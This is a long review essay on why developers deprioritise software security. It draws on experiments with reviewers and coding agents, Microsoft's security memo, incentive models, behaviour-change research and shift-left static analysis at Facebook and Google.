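Braz and colleagues say the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in percentages when an outcome is common. The share of reviewers who noticed the problem roughly tripled for the hash function. It rose far more for the log file, but from one reviewer in 33.

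The checklists had no added effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. The reviewers' comments suggest that some lacked the knowledge to use them. An item about weak hash functions helps only someone who knows that MD5 is weak, and one participant with a checklist had looked at MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". Others paid the list little attention. A much longer checklist seemed to help projects in Šmarjov's study, but teams used that one while building the software.

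In real work, a reviewer who concentrates on security might overlook an ordinary bug. This experiment would not have detected that, because Braz and colleagues had removed other problems from the code. Each participant also did only one review, and people might stop reading the sentence about security if it appeared in every review request. It would be worth testing the request again after six months of daily use, because a reminder takes so little effort and seems to explain much of the benefit in one of the phishing trials as well.

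### Reading a code of ethics

A code of ethics is about the least specific kind of instruction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works as one.

They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and decide what to do in 11 situations. In one, the developer could either copy data onto a personal hard drive to finish work at home or stay late at the office. About half of the participants read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

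The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

These results don't rule out that a code has some effect. The comparison group also received a general appeal to ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to "we have strong ethical standards". In some situations, nearly everyone chose the more careful option anyway, which left little room for improvement. The decisions were also hypothetical, but that probably made it easier to make the careful choice, since nobody had to tell a real manager that a product would be late.

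After the questionnaire, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other 44 had. This fits with the experiments on requests. McNamara and colleagues suggest that a news story about a similar decision may influence developers more than a list of principles. That is reasonable, but the students who remembered the story may already have cared more about such things.

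### Microsoft's memo and the two months that followed

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees about what he called Trustworthy Computing. Computer worms had spread through Microsoft's software the year before, and customers were losing patience. Gates told staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

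The month after this email, Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features, and about 8,500 engineers took security training and then searched the existing code for flaws. Gates wrote a year later that the halt had lasted nearly twice the planned 30 days and had cost more than $100 million. People often cite the email as proof that a clear message from the top can change a company, but Microsoft also changed how its engineers spent their days.

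The halt and the code search weren't enough. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a Windows flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released after both efforts. In 2004 the company made a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most of its products. Teams had to consider possible attacks during design, run static analysis, avoid certain risky programming functions, and pass a final security review before release.

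Microsoft's own figures suggest this helped. The company counted 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in the year after its 2001 release, and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, which went through the whole process before release. That is a fall of 45%, but it is a simple before-and-after comparison by the company that ran the programme. Many businesses were slow to adopt Vista, so attackers and researchers may have had less reason to examine it. But more people were looking for flaws in software than in 2001, which would have pushed the count up.

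Nobody can separate the effect of the email from the effects of the halt and the process. I think the email deserves some credit, since thousands of engineers could hardly have stopped work on the company's main product without support from the top.

The effect also faded, or at least didn't protect the company forever. In April 2024 a US government review board that had investigated how Chinese hackers broke into senior officials' email through Microsoft's systems judged the company's security culture inadequate. A month later Satya Nadella, the chief executive, sent staff a message much like the one from 2002, but this time the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

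### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited software companies to sign a voluntary pledge. At the launch 68 signed, and more than 200 others joined later. The pledge has seven goals, which include getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication (proof of identity besides the password), removing default passwords, and reducing whole classes of vulnerability. Signatories agreed to show measurable progress within a year or explain to CISA what had got in the way, but there is no penalty for failing.

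The pledge is more concrete than a code of ethics, and some signatories have reported improvements. Amazon Web Services, one of the original 68 signatories, said that customers had switched on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. But Amazon's decision to start requiring multi-factor authentication explains this increase much better than the pledge does. Amazon announced that decision in October 2023, seven months before the pledge.

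The same difficulty affects most of what signatories report. They choose which achievements to publish, and the companies that sign probably already had improvements under way. Nobody seems to have compared them with similar companies that didn't sign. The pledge may still help by giving a security engineer something to point to when a product manager asks why a task can't wait, though that effect is hard to measure.

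### Telling coding agents

People often give coding agents written rules. Agents don't get tired of reminders or worry about promotion, so one might expect them to follow rules more reliably than developers do. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same model.

The researchers set up 14 sequences of tasks. Each began with a task on which the agents had written working code that contained a vulnerability. The agent saw which security tests its code had failed and repaired the flaw 85.7% of the time. Later, in a new session, it received another task prone to the same type of flaw. The agents introduced the flaw in 26.7% of these later runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never dealt with the earlier flaw, so the earlier repair work made almost no difference.

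A new session starts without the earlier conversation, and none of the agents had saved a note about the repair. When the researchers kept the conversation going, the flaw became much rarer on close variants of the same task, but not on different tasks with the same type of flaw. Nearly half of the notes that the agents wrote on request were also tied to the original task, describing its particular functions or data fields instead of a general lesson.

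Guo and colleagues then tried giving the agents written guidance, without any earlier repair, at several levels of detail.

| Guidance | Later runs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 published OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the specific task | 6.9% |

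The first three kinds of guidance made no measurable difference. Improvement began when the text described where a principle applies and what the code must check there. For example, "validate all input" might become "when a program builds a file name from something a user typed, it must confirm that the file is in the permitted folder." The most specific instructions worked best, but someone who already knew about the flaw had to write them.

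This pattern resembles the one among developers, except that a general request to focus on security helped human reviewers a great deal, while a one-line reminder barely helped the agents. Part of the difference may be that the reviewers only had to look for problems, but the agents had to build something that worked. The researchers also chose tasks on which all three agents often failed, so a reminder might help more on easier ones.

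PRECEPT, the system the paper is named after, tries to produce useful guidance automatically. It starts with the published principles and runs an agent on training tasks. When the agent writes insecure code, the system works out whether a principle was missing, unread or misapplied, and drafts a revision for that class of code. It keeps the revision only if new runs show that the code becomes more secure and still works about as often. With the resulting library, the agents repeated a type of flaw in 11.5% of later runs. Asking the agents to write their own notes reduced the figure to 15.0%, so a far simpler method achieved much of the gain.

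On tasks that PRECEPT had not trained on, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code passed the security tests, up from about 80–82% without the library. The tests cover only known attacks on fairly small programming problems, and the agents all used the same model, so the improvement may be smaller in a large product.

Another approach is to train the model so that it needs no written reminder. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model on tasks where both had produced working code. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security risks that the task description did not state. The researchers therefore trained it on examples of security planning and testing as well as on secure code.

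They then continued the training in two ways. One rewarded the model for results, giving half a point for code that worked but was insecure and a full point for code that worked and was secure. The other trained the model to imitate what it would have written if it had seen a hint about the likely flaw. Both change what the model does when the user says nothing about security, the situation in which the unprompted freelancers stored passwords as plain text.

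When the model built web applications from scratch, the reward method raised the share of solutions that worked and were secure from 18.5% to 33.9%. When it added features to existing software, the hint method raised that share only from 13.3% to 15.3%, a difference small enough to be noise. Training on examples of secure code alone had lowered it to 9.3%. The model also improved slightly on a general programming test, so the security training did not reduce its ordinary coding ability.

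The two approaches can't be ranked from these numbers, because the researchers used different models and tasks. PRECEPT's library has the advantage that developers can read and correct it, and can use it with a model they can't retrain. Training has the advantage that nobody has to supply the right text, and some of what the model learned carried over to types of flaw that were not in its training. On one set of such tasks, the hint method raised the share of solutions that worked and were secure from 7.7% to 19.2%, but half of the solutions that worked were still insecure.

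## Why does knowing better not change what gets done first?

In *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2025), which draws on the worldwide survey described earlier, only two of 863 developers said that software security was not important. Even if the respondents were keener on security than most, few developers seem to need persuading that it matters. Developers who know better seem to put other work first mainly because it earns more credit, and because people in a hurry are less likely to see a problem as theirs to deal with.

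### Deming's case against slogans

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on manufacturing quality, advised managers to stop using slogans, exhortations and targets to ask workers for "zero defects". This is the tenth of his 14 points for managers, which Hunter quotes in full in *Eliminate Slogans, Exhortations and Targets*. Deming reasoned that most causes of poor quality "belong to the system" and lie beyond the workers' power. Someone at a badly adjusted machine can't make perfect parts by trying harder, and demanding them on a poster only creates resentment. Similarly, emailing the login team about security doesn't help if the product owner never schedules the work to lock accounts after wrong password guesses.

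Deming had nothing against teaching. His sixth point, as *Deming’s 14 Points* lists it, is to "institute training on the job".

If Deming was right, an appeal should fail when the obstacle is outside the worker's control and can succeed when it isn't. The evidence so far fits this fairly well. The freelancers who stored passwords had full control over a small job, and most of them added a hash once somebody asked. The software group learned a lot from its workshop, but it had no extra time for security and kept its old routines. These cases differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

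Hunter says a slogan can be useful only if the organisation really uses it to make decisions, and believes the hotel chain Ritz-Carlton does this with its motto. Microsoft's 2002 memo meets this condition, because the company stopped building new Windows features to act on it. Hunter also warns against crediting a slogan for success, since a winning sports team may say its slogan helped even though the losing teams had slogans too.

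### A worker with two tasks

It isn't clear from Deming's argument which part of the system pushes security down the list. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a more exact account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others.

Take an engineer who puts effort *t*₁ into features and *t*₂ into safety. The employer can't see effort, only some measure of the results, which includes random error. Pay consists of a fixed wage *β* plus a reward for each unit of measured output, *α*₁ for features and *α*₂ for safety. If measured output equals effort on average, the engineer chooses the efforts that maximise

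*β* + *α*₁*t*₁ + *α*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the personal cost of working. The full model also subtracts a cost for risk, because noisy measures make pay unpredictable, but with this kind of contract that cost doesn't depend on how the engineer splits the time.

The important assumption is that *C* depends only on total effort, so an hour of safety work is as tiring as an hour of feature work. The engineer then gains by moving time to whichever task has the higher reward, and will do some of both only if *α*₁ equals *α*₂. If nobody can measure safety, *α*₂ is effectively zero, and any reward for features draws effort away from safety.

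Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer could measure one of a worker's tasks well. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. A fixed wage avoids that distortion, provided people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

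In an invented example, an hour of feature work earns an engineer 3 points of credit. An hour of safety work prevents 5 points of loss, but the people who review the engineer's performance see only 10% of that, so it earns 0.5 points. If a training course doubles the benefit of each safety hour to 10 points, the credit rises to 1 point. That is still well below the 3 points for feature work, so the engineer keeps building features.

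Safety work earns more than features when its benefit multiplied by its visibility exceeds 3. That requires visibility above 60% before training, when the benefit is 5, but only above 30% after training, when the benefit is 10.

| Share of the benefit that reviewers see | Credit before training | Credit after training | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Features, with or without training |
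| 40% | 2 | 4 | Features before training, safety after it |
| 70% | 3.5 | 7 | Safety, with or without training |

Training and visibility therefore reinforce each other. For an untrained engineer whose safety work is 10% visible, neither training alone nor raising visibility to 40% alone changes the choice, but doing both does. Someone who tested only one could conclude that it was useless. Training an engineer whose safety work stays invisible also increases the company's loss when the engineer chooses features. If a feature hour is worth 3 points to the company, that loss is 2 points an hour before the course and 7 after it.

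Two other remedies follow from the model. An employer can weaken the reward for the competing task, for example by no longer counting shipped features in performance reviews. It can also split the job, giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. Splitting could work for the lockout after wrong guesses, which a security engineer could build separately. It would work less well for checking what users type into a form, because whoever writes the form has to get that right.

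Engineers don't spend all their time on whatever earns the most credit. The first hour of safety work on a neglected page probably prevents more harm than the tenth, which is a reason to divide time between safety work and work that earns more credit. Engineers also care about things no reviewer sees.

### What developers say motivates them

For *Software security in practice* (2025), Assal, Morkonda and colleagues interviewed 13 developers about their work at 15 companies. They originally planned to study only how developers learn about security. During the analysis, they realised that people with the necessary knowledge may still lack the motivation to use it, so they added a second question about motivation.

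One developer said security was a lower priority because "nobody would blame me as much" for a bad security decision as for a mistake that stopped the software from working. This is almost exactly the imbalance in the two-task model. Other interviewees lacked time, money or tools, thought security was somebody else's job, or believed their company was too small to attract attackers.

Developers can even have an incentive to leave a flaw unfixed. Ryan and colleagues mention a study by Palombo and colleagues in which developers were inclined to leave certain vulnerabilities in place because doing so saved them support calls.

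But the interviews also show motives that have little to do with credit. One developer would not feel comfortable giving users something insecure. Another began to pay more attention after realising how catastrophic a simple oversight could be. To include this kind of concern in the example, suppose an engineer cares about a fifth of the loss that safety work prevents, as well as wanting credit. At 10% visibility, a safety hour is then worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points to that engineer before training and 1 + 2 = 3 points after it, which ties with features. An appeal that made people care more could therefore lead someone with the right skills to put safety work first, even if reviewers noticed nothing.

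Assal and colleagues think this inner kind of motivation is the most promising. They rely on self-determination theory, which holds that people engage more and perform better when they value an activity themselves than when they act under pressure. In their interviews, developers who valued security were more willing to adopt security practices. But the researchers didn't examine anyone's code, so they can't tell whether those developers wrote safer software.

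Outside pressure also seemed to work in at least one company. Auditors there examined the changes and reviews, and if the company had failed the audit, it would have lost its certification and, according to the developer, all its customers. In the model's terms, the auditors made security visible and attached a large penalty to neglecting it.

Colleagues also affect motivation. One interviewee said that seeing others spend time on security suggests it is worth doing, and that it is harder to feel motivated in a company where nobody works on it. With only thirteen participants, all describing companies in North America, the study can't show how common any of these motives are. Some of the evidence also predates AI coding assistants, since the researchers presented early results in 2018.

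### What hurry does to attention

The two-task model assumes that the engineer sees both tasks and chooses between them. Under time pressure, people may never reach that choice. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) examined this in an experiment with 40 students training for religious work at Princeton Theological Seminary.

Each student prepared a short talk and then walked to the next building to record it. About half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass by a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a traveller then stops to help him. The rest were to speak about careers for seminary students. Before they set off, an assistant told some that they were late, some that the other building was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who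 coughed and groaned.

| Condition | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| On time | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Late | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Talk on careers | 6 of 21 (29%) |

Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but the talk did not. Darley and Batson add that, several times, a student on the way to speak about the parable stepped over the man.

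The study does not show that moral reminders do nothing, although people often retell it that way and the paper itself states that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior". A later blog post, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, correctly objects that the paper treats the lack of a significant result as evidence of no effect. Later papers made the same mistake about the course in the secure-coding contest. Students with the parable in mind helped almost twice as often as the others. Their odds of helping were 2.8 times as high, but with 40 students the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.75 to 10, so the reminder might have done nothing or helped a great deal.

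The result for hurry also depends on very few people. If two more of the ten late students had helped, the share who helped would have risen from 10% to 30%. An error in the random assignment put more than half of the students in the middle group, leaving the other two small.

The interviews afterwards may be more useful than the percentages. Almost all the hurried students remembered the man as someone who might have needed help, but many had not realized this as they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because someone was waiting for them, so they were torn between helping the man and helping the person who was waiting.

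On the evening before a release, one engineer on the login team may look at the password page without realizing that allowing unlimited guesses is a problem. Another may notice and say nothing because a colleague has promised a customer the new version by morning. A reminder or an automatic warning could help the first engineer. The second already knows about the problem and needs either a later deadline or permission to miss this one.

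A walk between two buildings takes a few minutes, though, while a software project takes weeks and gives people many chances to reconsider. Engineers can also write a problem down and return to it, which nobody could do for the man in the doorway. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that deadlines narrow attention, but it can't show how much they matter in software.

### When an AI assistant writes the code

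Developers can also pay less attention to security when an AI assistant writes the code. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them use an AI coding agent from Google. Each participant chose from three kinds of task, such as building the part of a website where people update their profiles. None of the task descriptions mentioned security requirements.

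By the main count in Bappy and colleagues' study, none of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although one passage says 12 left it out. Some had named relevant vulnerabilities in the interview just before. Bappy and colleagues call this the "prompting gap". They think developers still consider security, but now do so when reviewing the code instead of when writing it. By then, developers also want to be finished, which competes with checking for security.

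Most participants also missed security problems during review. Only two found any that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code accepted any user ID sent with a request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI responded by addressing attacks that flood a service with traffic, which the developer had not thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

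The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistant caused any of this. Many freelancers in the password study had also overlooked security. The stakes were low, and one participant who was satisfied with the result said they wouldn't have been in their actual job. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

The study is better evidence of how briefly a reminder lasts. These developers had just spent part of an hour discussing security with a researcher, and it didn't carry over into what they typed next. In the password experiments, the request that worked was part of the task.

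Some participants blamed their own habits or their employers. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and another complained that executives were pushing AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. Several had devised their own precautions, such as reusable instructions for the AI or limits on which files it could change. Asking the AI about remaining problems after each task takes the least effort of these precautions, and a company could easily make it a standard step.

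### What changes behaviour in other fields

People outside software also fail to do what they know they should. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Most of the behaviour concerned health or the environment, such as vaccination, condom use and recycling. The review groups attempts to change behaviour by what they were meant to alter.

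| Average effect on behaviour | Attempts to change the person | Attempts to change the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Knowledge, general skills, general attitudes, beliefs | Legal and administrative sanctions, trust in institutions |
| Small | Emotions, skills for the specific behaviour, attitudes to the specific behaviour | What others approve of, monitors and reminders, what others do, material incentives |
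| Medium | Habits | Social support |
| Large | None | Access to the behaviour |

Among the attempts to change the person, providing knowledge had the least effect. If 20% of people already do something, an effect at the top of the negligible range would raise that to about 26%, while the smallest effect that counts as large would raise it to about 52%.

Some courses belong above the bottom row. A lecture on common vulnerabilities mainly targets knowledge, but exercises with feedback on the participant's own work target skills for a specific behaviour. A meta-analysis of workplace training cited in the review found an average improvement of 0.62 standard deviations in work behaviour. The figure was 0.94 for programmed instruction, in which learners must answer each small step correctly before moving on.

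Albarracín and colleagues also explain why knowledge can seem to affect behaviour more than it does. People who know more about money tend to manage it better, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation fell to 0.09 when researchers measured knowledge first and behaviour later. One possible reason is that people learn about money because they are already managing it. Similarly, a survey showing that developers with more security knowledge follow more security practices would be weak evidence of what a course achieves.

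An earlier meta-analysis, *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016), seems to contradict this. It combined 204 experiments that had changed people's attitudes, their sense of what others do or expect (norms), or their confidence that they could do something (self-efficacy). The effects on intentions were about half a standard deviation, which the paper calls medium. The effects on behaviour were smaller, at 0.38 for attitudes, 0.36 for norms and 0.47 for self-efficacy.

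The two reviews are compatible, largely because the 2016 analysis included only experiments in which the treatment had changed the attitude, norm or confidence. It therefore shows what happens after that change. The 2024 review didn't require such a change, so its averages can include campaigns that changed nobody's mind. If half of all campaigns shifted attitudes and the other half did nothing, an effect of 0.38 would shrink to an average of 0.19, which is negligible by the 2024 review's standards.

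The findings of the two are also more consistent than their summaries suggest. The 2016 analysis was not about knowledge, and its effects on behaviour would all count as small on the 2024 scale. Confidence, norms and attitudes to a specific behaviour also rank above knowledge in the 2024 analysis. But even changing people's minds doesn't always change what they do. Some programmes teach pupils that they can improve their abilities through effort. In the experiments that did change pupils' beliefs about this, the average effect on what the pupils did was only 0.04 standard deviations.

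The ranking fits poorly with the two-task model, because material incentives had only a small effect on average. That average covers very different rewards, such as $24 for getting a COVID-19 vaccine. A promotion that depends on years of performance reviews may influence an engineer much more. Experiments with bonuses in software teams are a more direct test. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that credit explains everything.

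Social support worked better than money. The nearest equivalent in a software team is a colleague who helps with the security problem at hand, like the security engineer whose teammates began raising security issues themselves.

Access, the only category with a large average effect, is a broad one that includes making organ donation the default on forms, taxing alcohol, and bringing vaccines closer to people, which roughly doubled vaccination. For the login team, improving access could mean giving them a free afternoon to build the lock, or a ready-made login component that already has one. The review contains no evidence on software teams, so its ranking can help in choosing what to try with developers but not in predicting how well it will work.

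## Do problems get fixed when security checks come earlier?

Engineers fix more problems when a check comes earlier, if its warnings are usually right and reach the person changing the code. At Facebook, engineers fixed almost none of one tool's warnings when they received them as a separate list, but over 70% when the warnings appeared during code review. Earlier checks help much less with flaws already in the code, since somebody still needs time to fix those. The usual argument for checking early, that a late fix costs many times more, rests on weak evidence.

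### What a shift-left programme changes

Without such a programme, a company might run a scanner or hire testers shortly before release, and the security team would then send the developers a report. Under shift left, static analysis runs on each change while the engineer is still working on it. Warnings can appear in the editor, when the engineer compiles the code (turns it into a program the computer can run), or as automatic comments in code review.

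The engineer who wrote the code usually has to read the warning, judge whether it is right and fix the problem. Some companies divide the work differently. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes a security tool called Zoncolan that sends its warnings to the security engineer on call, who can then comment on the code change.

On the login page, a check like this could flag an outdated hash function within minutes. It probably wouldn't detect the missing lockout after wrong password guesses, because such tools mostly look for mistakes in existing code. Many checks are also advisory, so an engineer can ignore them and release anyway.

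### The claim that late fixes cost far more

One popular version of the claim is that an error costs 1 unit to fix during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Articles often credit these ratios to a study by the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who checks the sources of well-known claims about software, looked for the study and reports in *Rubric* that the textbook behind the ratios cites only course notes from 1981, and that the institute was an internal training programme. If the ratios came from real projects, those projects are at least 45 years old.

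The researcher Barry Boehm is a more respectable source. In 1976 and 1981 he published data from large projects at IBM and other companies, where the cost of a fix rose up to a hundredfold even before delivery. The cost rose less steeply on small projects. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's work. They also checked nine sources that another paper listed for the claim. Only Boehm's was based on real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

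The same researchers tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers timed their work and recorded where each mistake arose and where they found it. The table shows the median minutes per fix, including the time to find the problem and check the repair. Unit tests check small pieces of code, integration tests check how the pieces work together, and system tests check the whole product.

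| Where the mistake arose | Found in the first review | Found in unit tests | Found in integration tests | Found in system tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Menzies and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that they found no evidence of the effect. Mistakes in the requirements took about twice as long to fix in the later tests, and fix times varied so much that their statistical test could have missed a real increase of this size. But no increase in the data was close to hundredfold.

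The study has two important limits. All the projects used the same disciplined method, which may have kept late fixes easy, and two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. The measurements also stop before release, so the study can't test the figure of 60 to 100. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had reported steep increases well before release, which should have shown up in these measurements too.

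ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a smaller analysis of 7,000 defects from one project, points to a modest increase in the time needed to fix a defect. It models that time as growing with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. Under this model, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later.

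Facebook's own data are closer to the traditional claim. *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that engineers can fix a defect in minutes while writing the code and in hours during review, but can take days to deliver a fix once the defect is in use. Much of that time may be waiting, and the defects that survive until then may be harder to fix. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter *Computer Things* (2021), tentatively concludes that some errors do cost more when found late, mainly design errors. Those are probably the errors that automated checks are least likely to catch.

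Finding a vulnerability late is still risky, because an attacker may find it first. But buying a scanner to find vulnerabilities earlier probably won't save a company 99% of its repair costs.

### The same tool in two places

The better argument for early checks is that people act on them. Infer is a static-analysis tool that looks for crashes, memory errors and some security flaws in Facebook's software. Facebook first ran it every night on all the Android app's code. The team behind Infer reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team was surprised because it had worked hard on accuracy and thought fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

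The team then ran Infer whenever an engineer submitted a change for review. The analysis took about 15 minutes on average, and the tool posted its warnings alongside human reviewers' comments. The share of problems that developers fixed rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, and they gave two explanations. The first was the effort of switching tasks. A developer who gets a report about unrelated code has to put the current problem aside and work out how the other code behaves. During code review, the developer already has the right code in mind. The second was the difficulty of finding the right person to fix an old problem. Whoever caused it may have left the company, and a colleague who knows the surrounding code may never have worked on the faulty part. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person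 who just introduced the problem.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the nightly list, because the list covered the whole codebase, while the comments in review normally covered only problems that the change had introduced. Old problems may matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports a survey in which developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compiling to be real, but only 21% of those flagged in code already in the codebase. Tests and reviews had probably caught the serious ones by then. Facebook's first list was also short, and the company didn't randomly assign warnings to the list or to code review. The jump from almost zero to 70% therefore probably overstates the effect of timing alone, but the age of the code seems unlikely to explain all of it.

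A separate list of findings can also work if someone's job is to read it. Facebook's security experts search through Zoncolan's findings outside code review and create a task for the product team when a finding is important enough. The company reports action on more than 80% of Zoncolan's findings, but that figure combines these findings with the warnings shown during code review.

### How many false alarms engineers will accept

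Google had already tried showing warnings in code review, without success. This was the last of its three attempts to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. In 2006 it put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%, partly because many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix. Google then showed the warnings as comments in code review, but false alarms made developers lose trust in the tool. Engineers could also choose their own settings, so colleagues saw different warnings on the same code. Google dropped the system in 2011.

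Its replacement, Tricorder, allows a check to appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are "effective false positives". Google counts a warning as one if the developer sees it and does nothing useful in response. A correct warning therefore counts as a false positive if the developer doesn't understand it, and a mistaken warning doesn't if it leads to better code. Warnings must also be easy to understand, come with guidance on how to fix the problem, and concern something that could significantly affect code quality.

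Google enforces the rule with two buttons beside each warning, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018 reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and engineers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times.

Complaints can reveal a badly written warning even when the analysis is correct. One check told developers that they had given a text-formatting function too many values. About once a week, somebody mistakenly complained that the numbers matched. The function recognised only one of the placeholder codes these developers had used. The team rewrote the warning to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

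Clicks are an imperfect measure, since many people ignore a bad warning without clicking. The 10% limit was also somewhat arbitrary, though Google says that similar systems at other companies use the same one. More seriously, a tool can avoid false alarms by leaving out uncertain warnings, which lets more real flaws through. Facebook accepts more false alarms about security and privacy for this reason. It also uses more complex analysis than Google did. When Facebook looked at its fixes in 2017, more than half of those in some categories, including security, were for errors that a tool could find only by following the code through several procedures.

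For some types of error in old code, Google uses a program that writes the corrections, tests them and sends each one to the team that owns the code. Once the teams have approved them all, the compiler rejects any new case. Of the developers who had received such a correction, 57% were happy about it, 41% neutral and 2% annoyed.

Outsiders have less success with the same approach. For *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), researchers searched open-source projects for a flaw that lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, and sent 433 projects a ready-made fix. The maintainers accepted 46 (about 11%) and rejected 24, leaving 363 without a decision. Some of the projects may have been unmaintained. *DEPTEX* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers merged about 32% of automated fixes.

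### Too many warnings and too little time

Each early check may be useful, but together they can overwhelm engineers. Two years after describing Infer's success, Facebook reported that a single change could set off hundreds of automatic messages, and that an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. When a task passed through three or more owners, reassignment took up close to half the time needed to resolve it. The company added an "I'm not the right owner" button and removed the noisiest automatic reporters.

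False alarms also use up time. *The potential of LLM-generated reports in DevSecOps* (2024) cites research in which they made up more than half of all warnings. An engineer who gets 20 warnings a week and spends 15 minutes on each would waste two and a half hours if half were false. That is more than many developers in Ryan's survey spent on security in a week. Giving developers the checks without extra time to do them therefore leaves little time for repairs. The 2024 paper adds that developers under pressure to release often knowingly ignore security problems.

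Having someone responsible for the findings helps. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which developers responded much more often to security warnings if their project had a dedicated security engineer or a "security champion", a team member who takes a special interest in security. Projects that appoint such people may already care more about security, so the study doesn't show how much the appointment itself achieves.

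### How old the unfixed flaws are

The largest figures on backlogs come from Veracode, which sells security scanning and benefits when backlogs look alarming. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations had flaws that had stayed open for more than a year, up from 74% in 2025. Half of the flaws were gone after 243 days, slightly sooner than the 252 days of the year before. But Veracode's figure for fix time was only 171 days five years before the 2025 edition, according to Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt*. Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), an analysis of Veracode's data on 1.6 million applications, finds that the median organisation fixes about 10% of its flaws each month.

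These figures suggest that finding flaws sooner has not been enough to get them fixed. They don't show that shifting left failed, since better detection also lengthens the list of known flaws.

Independent studies give very different estimates of how long flaws last. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) examined shared Java libraries and found that 16.4% had known vulnerabilities in their latest release. Maintainers took 4.4 years on average to fix the vulnerabilities they did fix. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), which used a very large collection of open-source code, found a median of 34 days.

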